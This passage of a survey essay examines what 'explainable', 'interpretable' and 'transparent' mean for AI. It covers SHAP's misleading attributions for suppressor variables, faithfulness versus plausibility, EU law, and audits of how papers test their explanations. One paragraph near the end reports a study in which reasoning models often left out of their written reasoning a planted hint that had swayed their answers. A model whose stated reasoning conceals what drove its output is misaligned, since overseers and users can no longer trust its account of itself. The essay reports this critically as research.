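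φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain input i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of dividing up the output that has three attractive properties. The values add up to the output, an absent input gets a value of zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is the best argument that SHAP is more than just another heuristic. However, the theorem applies only once someone has chosen v, and there is more than one reasonable choice.

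Most models need all their inputs, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown ones, and there are two ways to do this. The interventional version uses values from the general population, whatever the known inputs are. The conditional, or observational, version uses values typical of people who share the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but their practical methods assume that the inputs are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are sure to agree only if the inputs really are independent.

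A small example adapted from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows what the numbers mean. Suppose a disease depends on a signal z that doctors cannot measure directly. They can measure x1 = z + d, which mixes the signal with noise d, and x2 = d, which is the noise alone. The signal and noise are independent and both average zero. The model f = x1 − x2 removes the noise and recovers z exactly.

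Haufe and colleagues describe a medical case with this structure. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease has to correct the blood pressure reading for age. In the example, x1 is the reading and x2 is the part of it due to age, both measured as differences from the population average.

Take a patient with z = 1 and d = 2, so that x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. The interventional version replaces an unknown input by its average, which is zero:

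| Known inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| x1 only | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| x2 only | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. The Shapley value of x1 is ½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−2)) = 3. For x2 it is ½ × (−2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 3) = −2. The two values add up to the output, 1.

### Correct about the model, misleading about patients

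The −2 correctly describes the model. Changing x2 in this patient's record from 2 to the average of 0, while leaving x1 alone, would raise the output from 1 to 3. But a doctor who sees a long negative bar beside "age" is likely to conclude that being older protects this patient. That is false, because x2 is independent of the target. Among real patients, a higher d raises x1 and x2 together and does not change the output.

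The model correctly outputs 1 for three patients with the same signal, z = 1, but the chart differs for each. For d = 2, it shows 3 for blood pressure and −2 for age. For d = 0, it shows 1 and 0, and for d = −2, it shows −1 and 2. The third patient's doctor would conclude from the chart that blood pressure lowers the risk and age raises it, although the three patients do not differ in anything relevant to the disease.

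Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input, but contains no information about the target on its own. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the values that popular methods assign to such an input in a simple classification problem. Interventional SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME and several others gave it a non-zero value whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated. A few methods gave it exactly zero, including one that uses Shapley values to divide a measure of the model's fit to the data.

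The conditional version reduces the error in the example but does not remove it. If z and d are normally distributed with equal spread, the model's expected output is 1.5 given only x1 = 3, and 0 given only x2. The Shapley values are then 1.25 and −0.25. Changing the reference can do better. If the method compares the patient with someone of the same age and average health, for whom x1 = x2 = 2, the interventional values become 1 and 0. A hospital might well prefer that chart, but it would need to know the role of age before choosing the comparison.

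Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which it is clearly wrong to read Shapley values as causal effects. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose rises by 40 if the patient has diabetes and by 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast. Shapley values based on conditional expectations count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is statistically sound, because the breakfast explains part of a high reading, but it does not mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes. Martin and Haufe's alternative method gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a causal diagram. They also call their method interventional, meaning that it intervenes on causes in the world. In the SHAP literature, the same word usually refers to swapping values in a record.

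Haufe and colleagues turn this type of failure into a formal test. A method has the "statistical association property" if it gives a non-zero value only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They argue that people rely on this property, usually without saying so, whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, discover risk factors or choose what to treat. A radiologist who saw weight on a feature unrelated to cancer might reject a good model. They want researchers to start with what users need to know, formally define a correct answer, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

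Their criterion is probably too strict to be a general definition of importance. Suppose two inputs are the results of fair coin tosses, written as +1 and −1, and the target is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it, and a scientist would want to know about both. Martin and Haufe accept that judging features one at a time misses such combinations. Wilming and colleagues also limit their result to linear data and call their definition of importance tentative. The wider demand still holds, because a SHAP value cannot be right or wrong until someone has said what it is supposed to show.

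### What attributions are good for

The best defence of SHAP is that people can use attributions as leads. A developer can use them to debug a model, as with the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, and a scientist can use them to choose which hypothesis to test first. Gilpin and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the tools, accept that engineers can work from partial explanations because engineers know the models' limits and can run experiments.

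Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both creators of SHAP, tested this defence in two settings in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). In one, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. They then set the features to the population average one by one, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a linear model this almost follows from the formula, since each interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The experiment shows that interventional values describe the model well, but it does not show that an applicant who changed those features would become more likely to repay.

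In the other setting, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by either type of Shapley value found more of the 40 than a random ranking would have, and the observational type did better. It spreads credit over correlated genes, which helps when the fitted model relies on one gene from a correlated group more or less by accident. Spreading credit this way is a fault when the question is about the model itself. In a model of five-year mortality, the observational values gave importance to body mass index, which was not among the model's inputs.

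Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version of SHAP depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data. This advice is sensible, and it is hard to reconcile with calling a model explainable without naming the version or the purpose. Any hypotheses about the world that researchers draw from SHAP also depend on which model they trained. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that several credit models with similarly low error had different SHAP explanations, and in some cases the order of feature importance differed too.

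Haufe and colleagues doubt that attributions are reliable even for debugging. A large value for race may mean only that the model is removing race-related variation from another input. But a developer can check for this. In the worked example, a developer puzzled by the −2 could plot x2 against the target and see no relation, then delete x2 and see the errors grow. These checks, prompted by the chart, would reveal what x2 does. A false lead takes up some of a developer's time, because the next step is to test it. A nurse who reads the same bar at a bedside cannot test it this way. The defence therefore supports a sentence such as "we used SHAP to look for errors in the model", which few readers would misunderstand.

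### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

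The explanation in the worked example is faithful but implausible. The −2 accurately describes how the model treats x2, but a doctor would find it implausible that age protects against the disease. When authors report that clinicians found the top features medically reasonable, they therefore have evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

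A user evaluation can show that an explanation helps people make better decisions without showing that it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Conversely, a faithful explanation may be far too long to help anyone.

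Language models can write a fluent, plausible reason for almost any output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of itself persuasive even when its prediction was wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text a model writes while working on a problem can set out a valid route to the answer that is not the route the model took. A hospital that used a language model to turn SHAP charts into sentences would therefore have to verify the sentences as well as the charts. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies a system of this type and breaks the written explanation into single claims to check each one.

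Feature attributions are easier to test than prose explanations, but the tests can give conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures apply to explanations that pick out a few inputs. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score drops without those inputs, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is how far the score drops with only those inputs, so a small drop is good.

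Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict, as an invented case shows. A hospital's record stores a recent admission in two fields, and the model needs only one of them. It gives a patient a score of 0.9 from the full record, 0.6 from one or both admission fields without age, and 0.2 from age alone. One explanation names the first admission field and another names age. Removing the first admission field changes nothing, because the second remains, while removing age lowers the score by 0.3. The explanation that names age therefore does better on comprehensiveness. The one that names the admission field does better on sufficiency, because keeping only that field gives a score of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for keeping only age.

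Shanklin and colleagues take faithfulness to mean that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model. They do not conclude that one of the measures is wrong, because an attribution can be read as a prediction of how the score would change, as a ranking, or as a short list of the features that matter. Whoever evaluates the attribution has to choose a reading and justify it by the use. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The guidance gives two example methods, which compare the applicant with the average of those who barely passed or with the average of all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference profile. A different comparison may produce different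 reasons for the same refusal.

Even on a single measure, the faithfulness of an explanation method varies between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a rank-based score on which random attributions get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 on housing data and 0.29 on wine data, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31. These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to assess it for each model and task. They also mean that an author cannot rely on a good score from another dataset to show that a method is faithful on their own.

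Even with a high faithfulness score, the explanation in the worked example would leave the doctor with a false conclusion about age. A common test of faithfulness removes a feature and checks whether the predictions get worse. Without x2, the prediction becomes x1 = z + d, and its error grows from zero to d. The test correctly shows that x2 is important to the model, but the doctor's conclusion is still false. Wilming and colleagues found the same problem with a standard test of this type, which is why Haufe and colleagues hold that faithfulness is not enough for the purposes people have in mind.

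### Systems A, B and C

System A, the points card, needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If a nurse asks why a patient's risk is high, the ticked items are a complete and faithful explanation of the score. Yet an author who requires a post-hoc method would have to run SHAP on the card before calling it explainable, because nobody has applied one. Nurses probably understand the score, though nobody has tested this, and they can still make the mistake about age with a simple model. Haufe and colleagues show that even the best linear model can give weight to a suppressor. If the card took off a point for being over 75, a nurse could add up the score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about old patients.

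System B is a boosted-tree model with a separate tool, SHAP, for explaining its scores. If the software calculates the SHAP values exactly, the bars accurately show how the difference between this patient's score and the reference is divided among the inputs. They do not show how the several hundred trees produced the score. The chart can partly explain why the score is above average, but the nurse cannot learn from it what would keep the patient out of hospital. Only a user evaluation could show whether the staff understand this distinction.

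System C, the secret neural network, comes with no explanation of any single score. The company's trial results may show that the system works, but they don't explain why a patient received a particular score. The weights are a faithful account of how the system computes its scores, but the hospital cannot see them and nobody could follow them. General-purpose SHAP requires only a way to submit altered records and read the new scores. If the hospital's software allows this, a technician could produce a bar chart for every patient within days. An author who considers any system explainable once SHAP has been applied would then call system C explainable, although the company had disclosed nothing and no one had checked whether the charts were accurate or whether any nurse could read them.

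## What "transparent" can mean in computing, medicine and law

Authors apply "transparent" to more kinds of things than "explainable" or "interpretable". They may mean that people can follow how a model works, or that its owner has published the code, weights or training data. They may also mean that the developers have fully reported how they built and tested it, or that the people affected by a decision know the grounds for it and that AI played a part. A system can be transparent in any one of these ways without the others.

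### Transparent in one way only

Suppose the hospital shows system A, the points card, only to staff, keeps no record of how anyone chose or tested the points, and never mentions the score to patients. Any nurse can still follow the card and redo every calculation, but outsiders cannot inspect any of it, and patients do not know the score exists.

The maker of system C, the secret neural network, already describes its training patients and publishes trial results. If it also reported how it selected those patients, which versions it discarded and for which patients the score is often wrong, it would have fully reported the system's development and testing while keeping the weights secret. It could instead put the code and weights online and withdraw its reports. Any programmer could then run the network, but nobody could follow how it calculates a score, and the files alone would not show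 whether it had ever worked in a hospital.

Telling patients requires neither step. The hospital could tell a patient that AI software put her risk at 31%, that anyone above 30% gets a follow-up visit, and that with one fewer recent admission her score would have been 24%. Staff can find the last figure by resubmitting her record with one recent admission removed. Even with all this information, neither she nor the staff could say how the network reached its result.

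| Version of the system | People can follow the workings | Owner publishes code and weights | Developers report building and testing | Patients know about the AI and the grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the card for staff only | Yes, the staff | No | No | No |
| C, with only code and weights online | No | Yes | No | No |
| C, with only a full report | No | No | Yes | No |
| C, with only a notice to each patient | No | No | No | Yes |

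Using "transparent" both for published models and for models that people can follow misleads nobody if secrecy is the only thing that stops people from following a model. Rudin judged this to be the case with COMPAS.

### A transparent model or a transparent system

In machine learning, "transparent" usually describes the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, calls a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". The words "by itself" exclude help from a separate tool, so a SHAP chart cannot make system B, the boosted trees, transparent.

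Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not keep to this definition in their survey. In the introduction, they describe transparency as "the search for a direct understanding" of a model's mechanism, which would make it an activity. In the section on terminology, they write that interpretability is "also expressed as transparency", then define the two separately. They wrote that section because other authors were using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

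Researchers in human-computer interaction often apply "transparent" to the whole system, including what appears on the screen. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, define transparent AI as a system that "provides information about its decision-making processes". A designer can achieve this with a simple model or by adding explanations to a complex one, so system B and its chart would qualify. The article also uses "transparent models" for models simple enough for people to interpret, so a transparent system may contain a model that is not transparent. Mohseni and colleagues make this distinction deliberately, but a reader who misses whether the adjective describes the system or the model will misunderstand the term.

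Researchers who define transparency as a property of the system can also try to measure it in users. Mohseni and colleagues cite a crowdsourced experiment in which Rader and colleagues gave people different types of explanation of a social media news feed. Their measures of transparency included how aware people were of the system's behaviour, which every type of explanation raised. Awareness could be high even if users couldn't follow one step of the algorithm, and low for a very simple algorithm if nobody read the explanation.

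### Clinical meaning and device information

In medicine, demand for models that doctors could follow predates the current tools. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, describe DIAGNO-II, an early program for psychiatric diagnosis. Its developers compared decision trees with two statistical methods and found no clear difference in performance. They chose the trees because the data, structure and computations matched clinicians' knowledge, and they assumed that clinicians reason in similar steps.

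Joyce and colleagues keep the idea of a match with clinical knowledge but apply it to only part of the model. They write a model as

y = g(f(x)),

where x stands for the inputs, f turns them into features, and g turns the features into the output y. Transparency concerns only the inputs and features. These should "stand in close correspondence to how humans understand the same inputs", or the relationships between them should have a clinically meaningful interpretation. A model that uses a patient's age and test score unchanged meets this definition, and so does one that uses a stated combination, such as age plus the square of the test score. If nobody can write the features as a formula, a display may still show that the model groups patients sensibly, for example by keeping young patients with low test scores apart from older patients with the same scores.

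In this scheme, interpretability concerns g. A model is interpretable if someone can describe how g transforms its inputs into outputs, if its parameters have a clinical meaning, or if users can explore how the output responds to the inputs. Logistic regression meets all three conditions. For instance, a weight of 0.7 means one more unit of an input roughly doubles the odds of the outcome. Joyce and colleagues call their notion of interpretability "akin to" algorithmic transparency, so they use "interpretability" for part of what Lipton called "transparency".

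Joyce and colleagues applied the definitions to a 2021 study by Kalmady and colleagues, who used brain scans to identify people likely to have obsessive compulsive disorder. Two of the study's designs fed the scans through layers of learned filters, and Joyce and colleagues judged these neither transparent nor interpretable. A third design first gave each brain region a value proportional to its probability of being "pathological". They judged this design transparent because a psychiatrist can make sense of such values, and interpretable because of the way the study presented its results.

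The scheme's weak point is the line between f and g. System B reads ordinary fields from the record, such as age. If f passes them on unchanged and g contains all the trees, system B is transparent under Joyce and colleagues' definition, although it is not under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition and nobody can trace its sum. The scheme's own example has the same problem. Joyce and colleagues place the weighted sum of logistic regression in f, but then count the weights as the structure of g. Readers could therefore check the label only if an author who adopts these definitions stated where f ends.

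Regulators of medical devices use "transparency" mainly to mean communication. In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint guiding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, effective transparency gets "information that could impact risks and patient outcomes" to everyone who might deal with a device, including patients, health care providers and those who pay for care, to help them make informed decisions.

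A warning that system C performs poorly for patients over 80 would be such information. The company could make its product much more transparent in this sense and still keep the weights secret. A hospital choosing between two products would probably learn more from their trial results than from their weights, so the regulators' usage is a separate sense of the word rather than a weaker version of the one in computing.

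### Transparency in European law

Lawyers in the European Union (EU) also used the word before the debate about black boxes. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) examined ten EU laws on subjects from financial markets to working conditions. All ten required transparency but none defined it, so the researchers looked at which actions the laws associated with the word. These included explaining information so that the recipient understands it, reporting to authorities, storing records and making documents public. A company with excellent records could perform many of these duties even if nobody understood its model.

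Kiseleva and colleagues selected only ten laws and did not intend the selection to be complete. Their finding still suggests a difference between fields rather than terminological drift, since lawyers did not take their usage from computer scientists.

Kiseleva and colleagues distinguish three layers of transparency in healthcare: developers should understand their own system, developers should inform clinicians, and clinicians should inform patients. They hold that each layer requires the one before it, but this is too strong for simple information. A patient can learn from the notice about system C how one fewer admission would have changed her score, and staff can write that notice even if the company's own engineers cannot follow the network. The claim is more convincing when a patient asks whether the network computed her score on a sound medical basis.

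### The disputed "right to explanation"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies "transparent" to information that organisations give to people. Article 12 requires this information to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Here the word describes the writing in a letter or web page, regardless of how the software behind it works.

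Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made by software alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR refers to "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of its introductory text.

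Scholars dispute whether these provisions create a "right to explanation", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises both sides. Sceptics argued that Article 22 protects people from being subject to certain decisions but gives them no right to have those decisions explained, and that recitals are not binding. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that this was the wrong question, because the GDPR's rights in combination required explanation in practice. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) treats the right as implicit. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes interpretations ranging from a very limited "right to be informed" to a full right to explanation.

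The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

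An Austrian court ordered the company to provide meaningful information, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the order. She challenged this in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the company's answer.

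The Court of Justice had to interpret the GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which differs between translations. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts use words that mean "useful", the Romanian text uses one that means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts use words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They did the same with "logic", for which the Czech text has a word for "procedure" and the Polish text a word for "principles". They concluded that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A court can settle a word's meaning in this way because its reading binds other courts, but a survey of AI terminology has no such authority.

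The judges concluded that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company could not satisfy this right with "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or with a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also could not plead that the system was too complex to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

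Publishing a model does not satisfy this right, nor does the right require that people be able to follow the whole model. But the words "actually applied" require something close to faithfulness. If Dun & Bradstreet reached its result by a procedure other than equal weighting, it must explain that procedure, even if its first account sounded plausible. When companies claim that information is a trade secret, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires them to show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

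After the judgment, the right still covers only decisions within Article 22, which are those that software makes alone. The Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can count as such a decision when the recipient relies on it heavily. If doctors use system C's score as one consideration among many, a patient may have no claim under these provisions.

AI researchers often leave out both the limits and the dispute. Mohseni and colleagues wrote in 2020, five years before the judgment, that the GDPR had established a legal right to explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states without qualification that Article 22 "establishes a right to an explanation". Such a right has had much better support since 2025, but the Court found it in Article 15 and treated it as a means of exercising the rights in Article 22.

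### The EU AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act uses "transparency" for several different duties. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires the operation of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a hospital, so Article 13 does not entitle patients to anything. The system's provider must supply instructions that state its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must cover the system's performance for particular groups and its training data only "when appropriate", and its ability to help explain its output only "where applicable".

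Article 13 does not require anyone to publish code or weights. The company behind system C could meet much of the list by expanding its existing reports. It is less clear whether a risk score alone lets a hospital "interpret" the output. Kiseleva and colleagues raised this question about the 2021 draft, and Article 13 still does not define the word.

Article 86, in the European Commission's text, does give affected people the right to get from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of a system's output. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does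 not already provide it. A deployer could probably explain a system's role, for example that a low score sent an application to a human reviewer, without explaining how the system produced the score.

Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in employment, education and essential services, and excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. Medical devices come under Annex I, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes. If system C is high-risk only because it is a medical device, its patients have no right under Article 86.

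Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain other uses. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the European Commission's guidelines exclude customer service staff who use AI assistance. A nurse who reads system C's score from a screen and talks to the patient seems to be in a similar position, so Article 50 probably does not require the nurse to mention the system.

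An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates. As of December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Duty in the AI Act | Start date | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50: tell people about direct interaction with AI, deepfakes and certain other uses | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Article 50: mark the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
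| Article 86: explain individual decisions to affected people | 2 August 2026 | Formally yes, but its effect is uncertain |
| Article 13: transparency to deployers, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Article 13: transparency to deployers, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 | No |

The postponement makes it uncertain whether Article 86 can be used yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delays three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter and keeps its original date, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and one of the delayed sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Someone who demanded an explanation today could point to the original date, and the deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

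The delay could be permanent for some products. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. System C might never have to meet Article 13 if a private hospital had bought it in 2026 and the company never substantially redesigned it. An application paper that calls a model "transparent as the AI Act requires" should specify which article it means and whether that article applies to the model.

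### Written reasoning as transparency

More recently, "transparent" has also been used for the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. If a hospital replaced system C with such a model, doctors could read a page of medical argument beside each risk score and follow every sentence, much as a nurse follows the points card. But the card is the calculation itself, whereas the argument is text that a neural network produced. *State over Tokens* warns that such text may not match how the network reached its answer.

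In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how much models' written reasoning leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

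Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test also detects only one kind of omission, and text that leaves out a hint may describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. But readers could not have found the omission from the text alone. The researchers found it because they had planted the hint and could compare the answers with and without it. A lender that sent applicants a language model's written reasoning would need similar evidence from outside the text to show that the reasoning described the procedure "actually applied".

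## What audits of published papers found

Several teams have searched or read large numbers of published papers to find out what authors mean by labels such as "explainable" and "interpretable". Most counted whether authors had tested their explanations, since a test is easier to find in a paper than an intended meaning. These counts are only indirect evidence of what authors meant. Authors who tested nothing may have used the word loosely, or they may have meant something that needs no test on users, such as that the model is short enough to print in full.

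### How often authors test their explanations

Mainali and Weber found their 187 application papers through Scopus, a database of academic literature. Their search returned 487 papers in English that used a word such as "explainable" or "interpretability" and referred to SHAP or LIME. They dropped 201 that were not open access and five more that they could not download. Mainali read the remaining 281 in full and excluded 94, either because they were surveys, frameworks or tutorials, or because they mentioned the word "explainable" but used no explanation method.

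Their standard for a test was generous. Any experiment on the quality of the explanations counted, and a case study was enough. Even so, the authors of 152 papers (81%) had not evaluated their explanation method. The share depends on what they used:

| Explanation method in the paper | Papers | Not evaluated | Share not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME | 17 | 14 | 82% |
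| Several methods, such as SHAP and LIME | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| A new method | 49 | 33 | 67% |

Only 10% of the teams that used unmodified SHAP tested its output, compared with 33% of those that proposed a new method. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance between groups of this size. Teams that combined several methods also tested more often, but all six of their tests compared different tools' explanations with each other, and tools can agree on a wrong explanation. Most of the 16 teams that tested a new method used numerical measures such as stability or agreement with the model's predictions. Mainali and Weber noted a lack of qualitative work with users.

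The main weakness of the 81% figure is that every paper in the sample had to refer to SHAP or LIME, so a paper that printed a points card and called it interpretable would probably have been left out. The figure describes papers that attach a post-hoc method to a model and cannot be extended to other uses of the label. The restriction to open-access papers removed two in five of the search results, and nobody knows whether authors in subscription journals test more or less often. Mainali alone read the full texts, but mistakes in that reading are unlikely to change the result much. If Mainali had missed a test in a fifth of the papers marked as untested, the share without one would still be about 65%.

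Researchers who publish new explanation methods at leading conferences evaluate their explanations better than researchers who write application papers. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% contained only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, and 58% included some measurement of the explanations' quality. The two audits classified evidence differently, so a few worked examples might count as a case study for Mainali and Weber but as an anecdote for Nauta and colleagues. If both audits had used the same criteria, the gap between application papers and conference papers would probably be even wider.

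Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, but most conference authors who measured any of them measured only one or two. In 73 papers they measured exactly one, often "coherence", which Nauta and colleagues use to mean plausibility. They chose "correctness", meaning faithfulness, less often. An author can therefore report a quantitative evaluation without having checked whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

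Most studies that apply deep learning to recordings of patients' voices make no technical check of their explanations. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar et al., 2026) reviewed 30 such studies, which aimed to detect conditions such as Parkinson's disease or depression, or to recognise impaired speech. Seven made some technical check, in most cases by seeing whether the same patterns appeared in other datasets. Ten only compared the explanations with earlier medical findings, and twelve did neither. These groups add up to 29 because the review leaves out a study of mild brain injury. The review's text and table also differ on which study checked explanations against human annotations, though both give seven as the number of studies with a technical check.

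The result depends heavily on what Ebraheem and colleagues counted as an explanation method. They included ablation, in which researchers remove part of a model or its inputs and measure how far performance falls, and t-SNE, which plots a network's internal representations in two dimensions. Seven of the twelve studies in the worst group used no other method. Researchers routinely use both to check a network, so these seven studies may never have been meant to explain anything to a doctor, and their missing validation may not be a failing. Ebraheem and colleagues also cite a review of AI in cardiology in which 47% of studies had no formal evaluation of explanations, so the rate seems to vary even within medicine.

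### How often they test them on people

A user evaluation is a stricter test than a technical check, and Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that very few papers report one in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months refining a Scopus search with a professional librarian. The search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned something like user feedback or human evaluation. Three people scored each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported an evaluation with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

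This figure is hard to accept because of the search string, which the paper prints in full. The group of 253 includes only papers whose title or abstract contains "human", "user" or a close variant, followed almost immediately by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The string does not include "study", "participant", "clinician" or "questionnaire". It would have missed an abstract that read "In a user study, 40 clinicians predicted the model's output more accurately with our explanations", even though that describes a good user evaluation. In their conclusion, Suh and colleagues give "human studies" as an example of the terms they found, but their string would not catch that phrase.

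The search also covered only titles and abstracts, so papers that described a user evaluation only in the body counted as having none. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The 0.7% is therefore the share of papers that contain a human evaluation and mention it in the title or abstract in words the search looked for. This almost certainly understates the share that contain one.

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the main text of each paper, found user studies in 22% of theirs, about thirty times Suh and colleagues' rate. The 22% can't simply be applied to Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers, because those include preprints and papers of every other kind, while Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers that introduce a method at a leading conference and have to convince demanding reviewers. The true share for the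 wider literature could lie anywhere between the two rates. Suh and colleagues could have estimated it better by reading a random sample of a few hundred papers in full.

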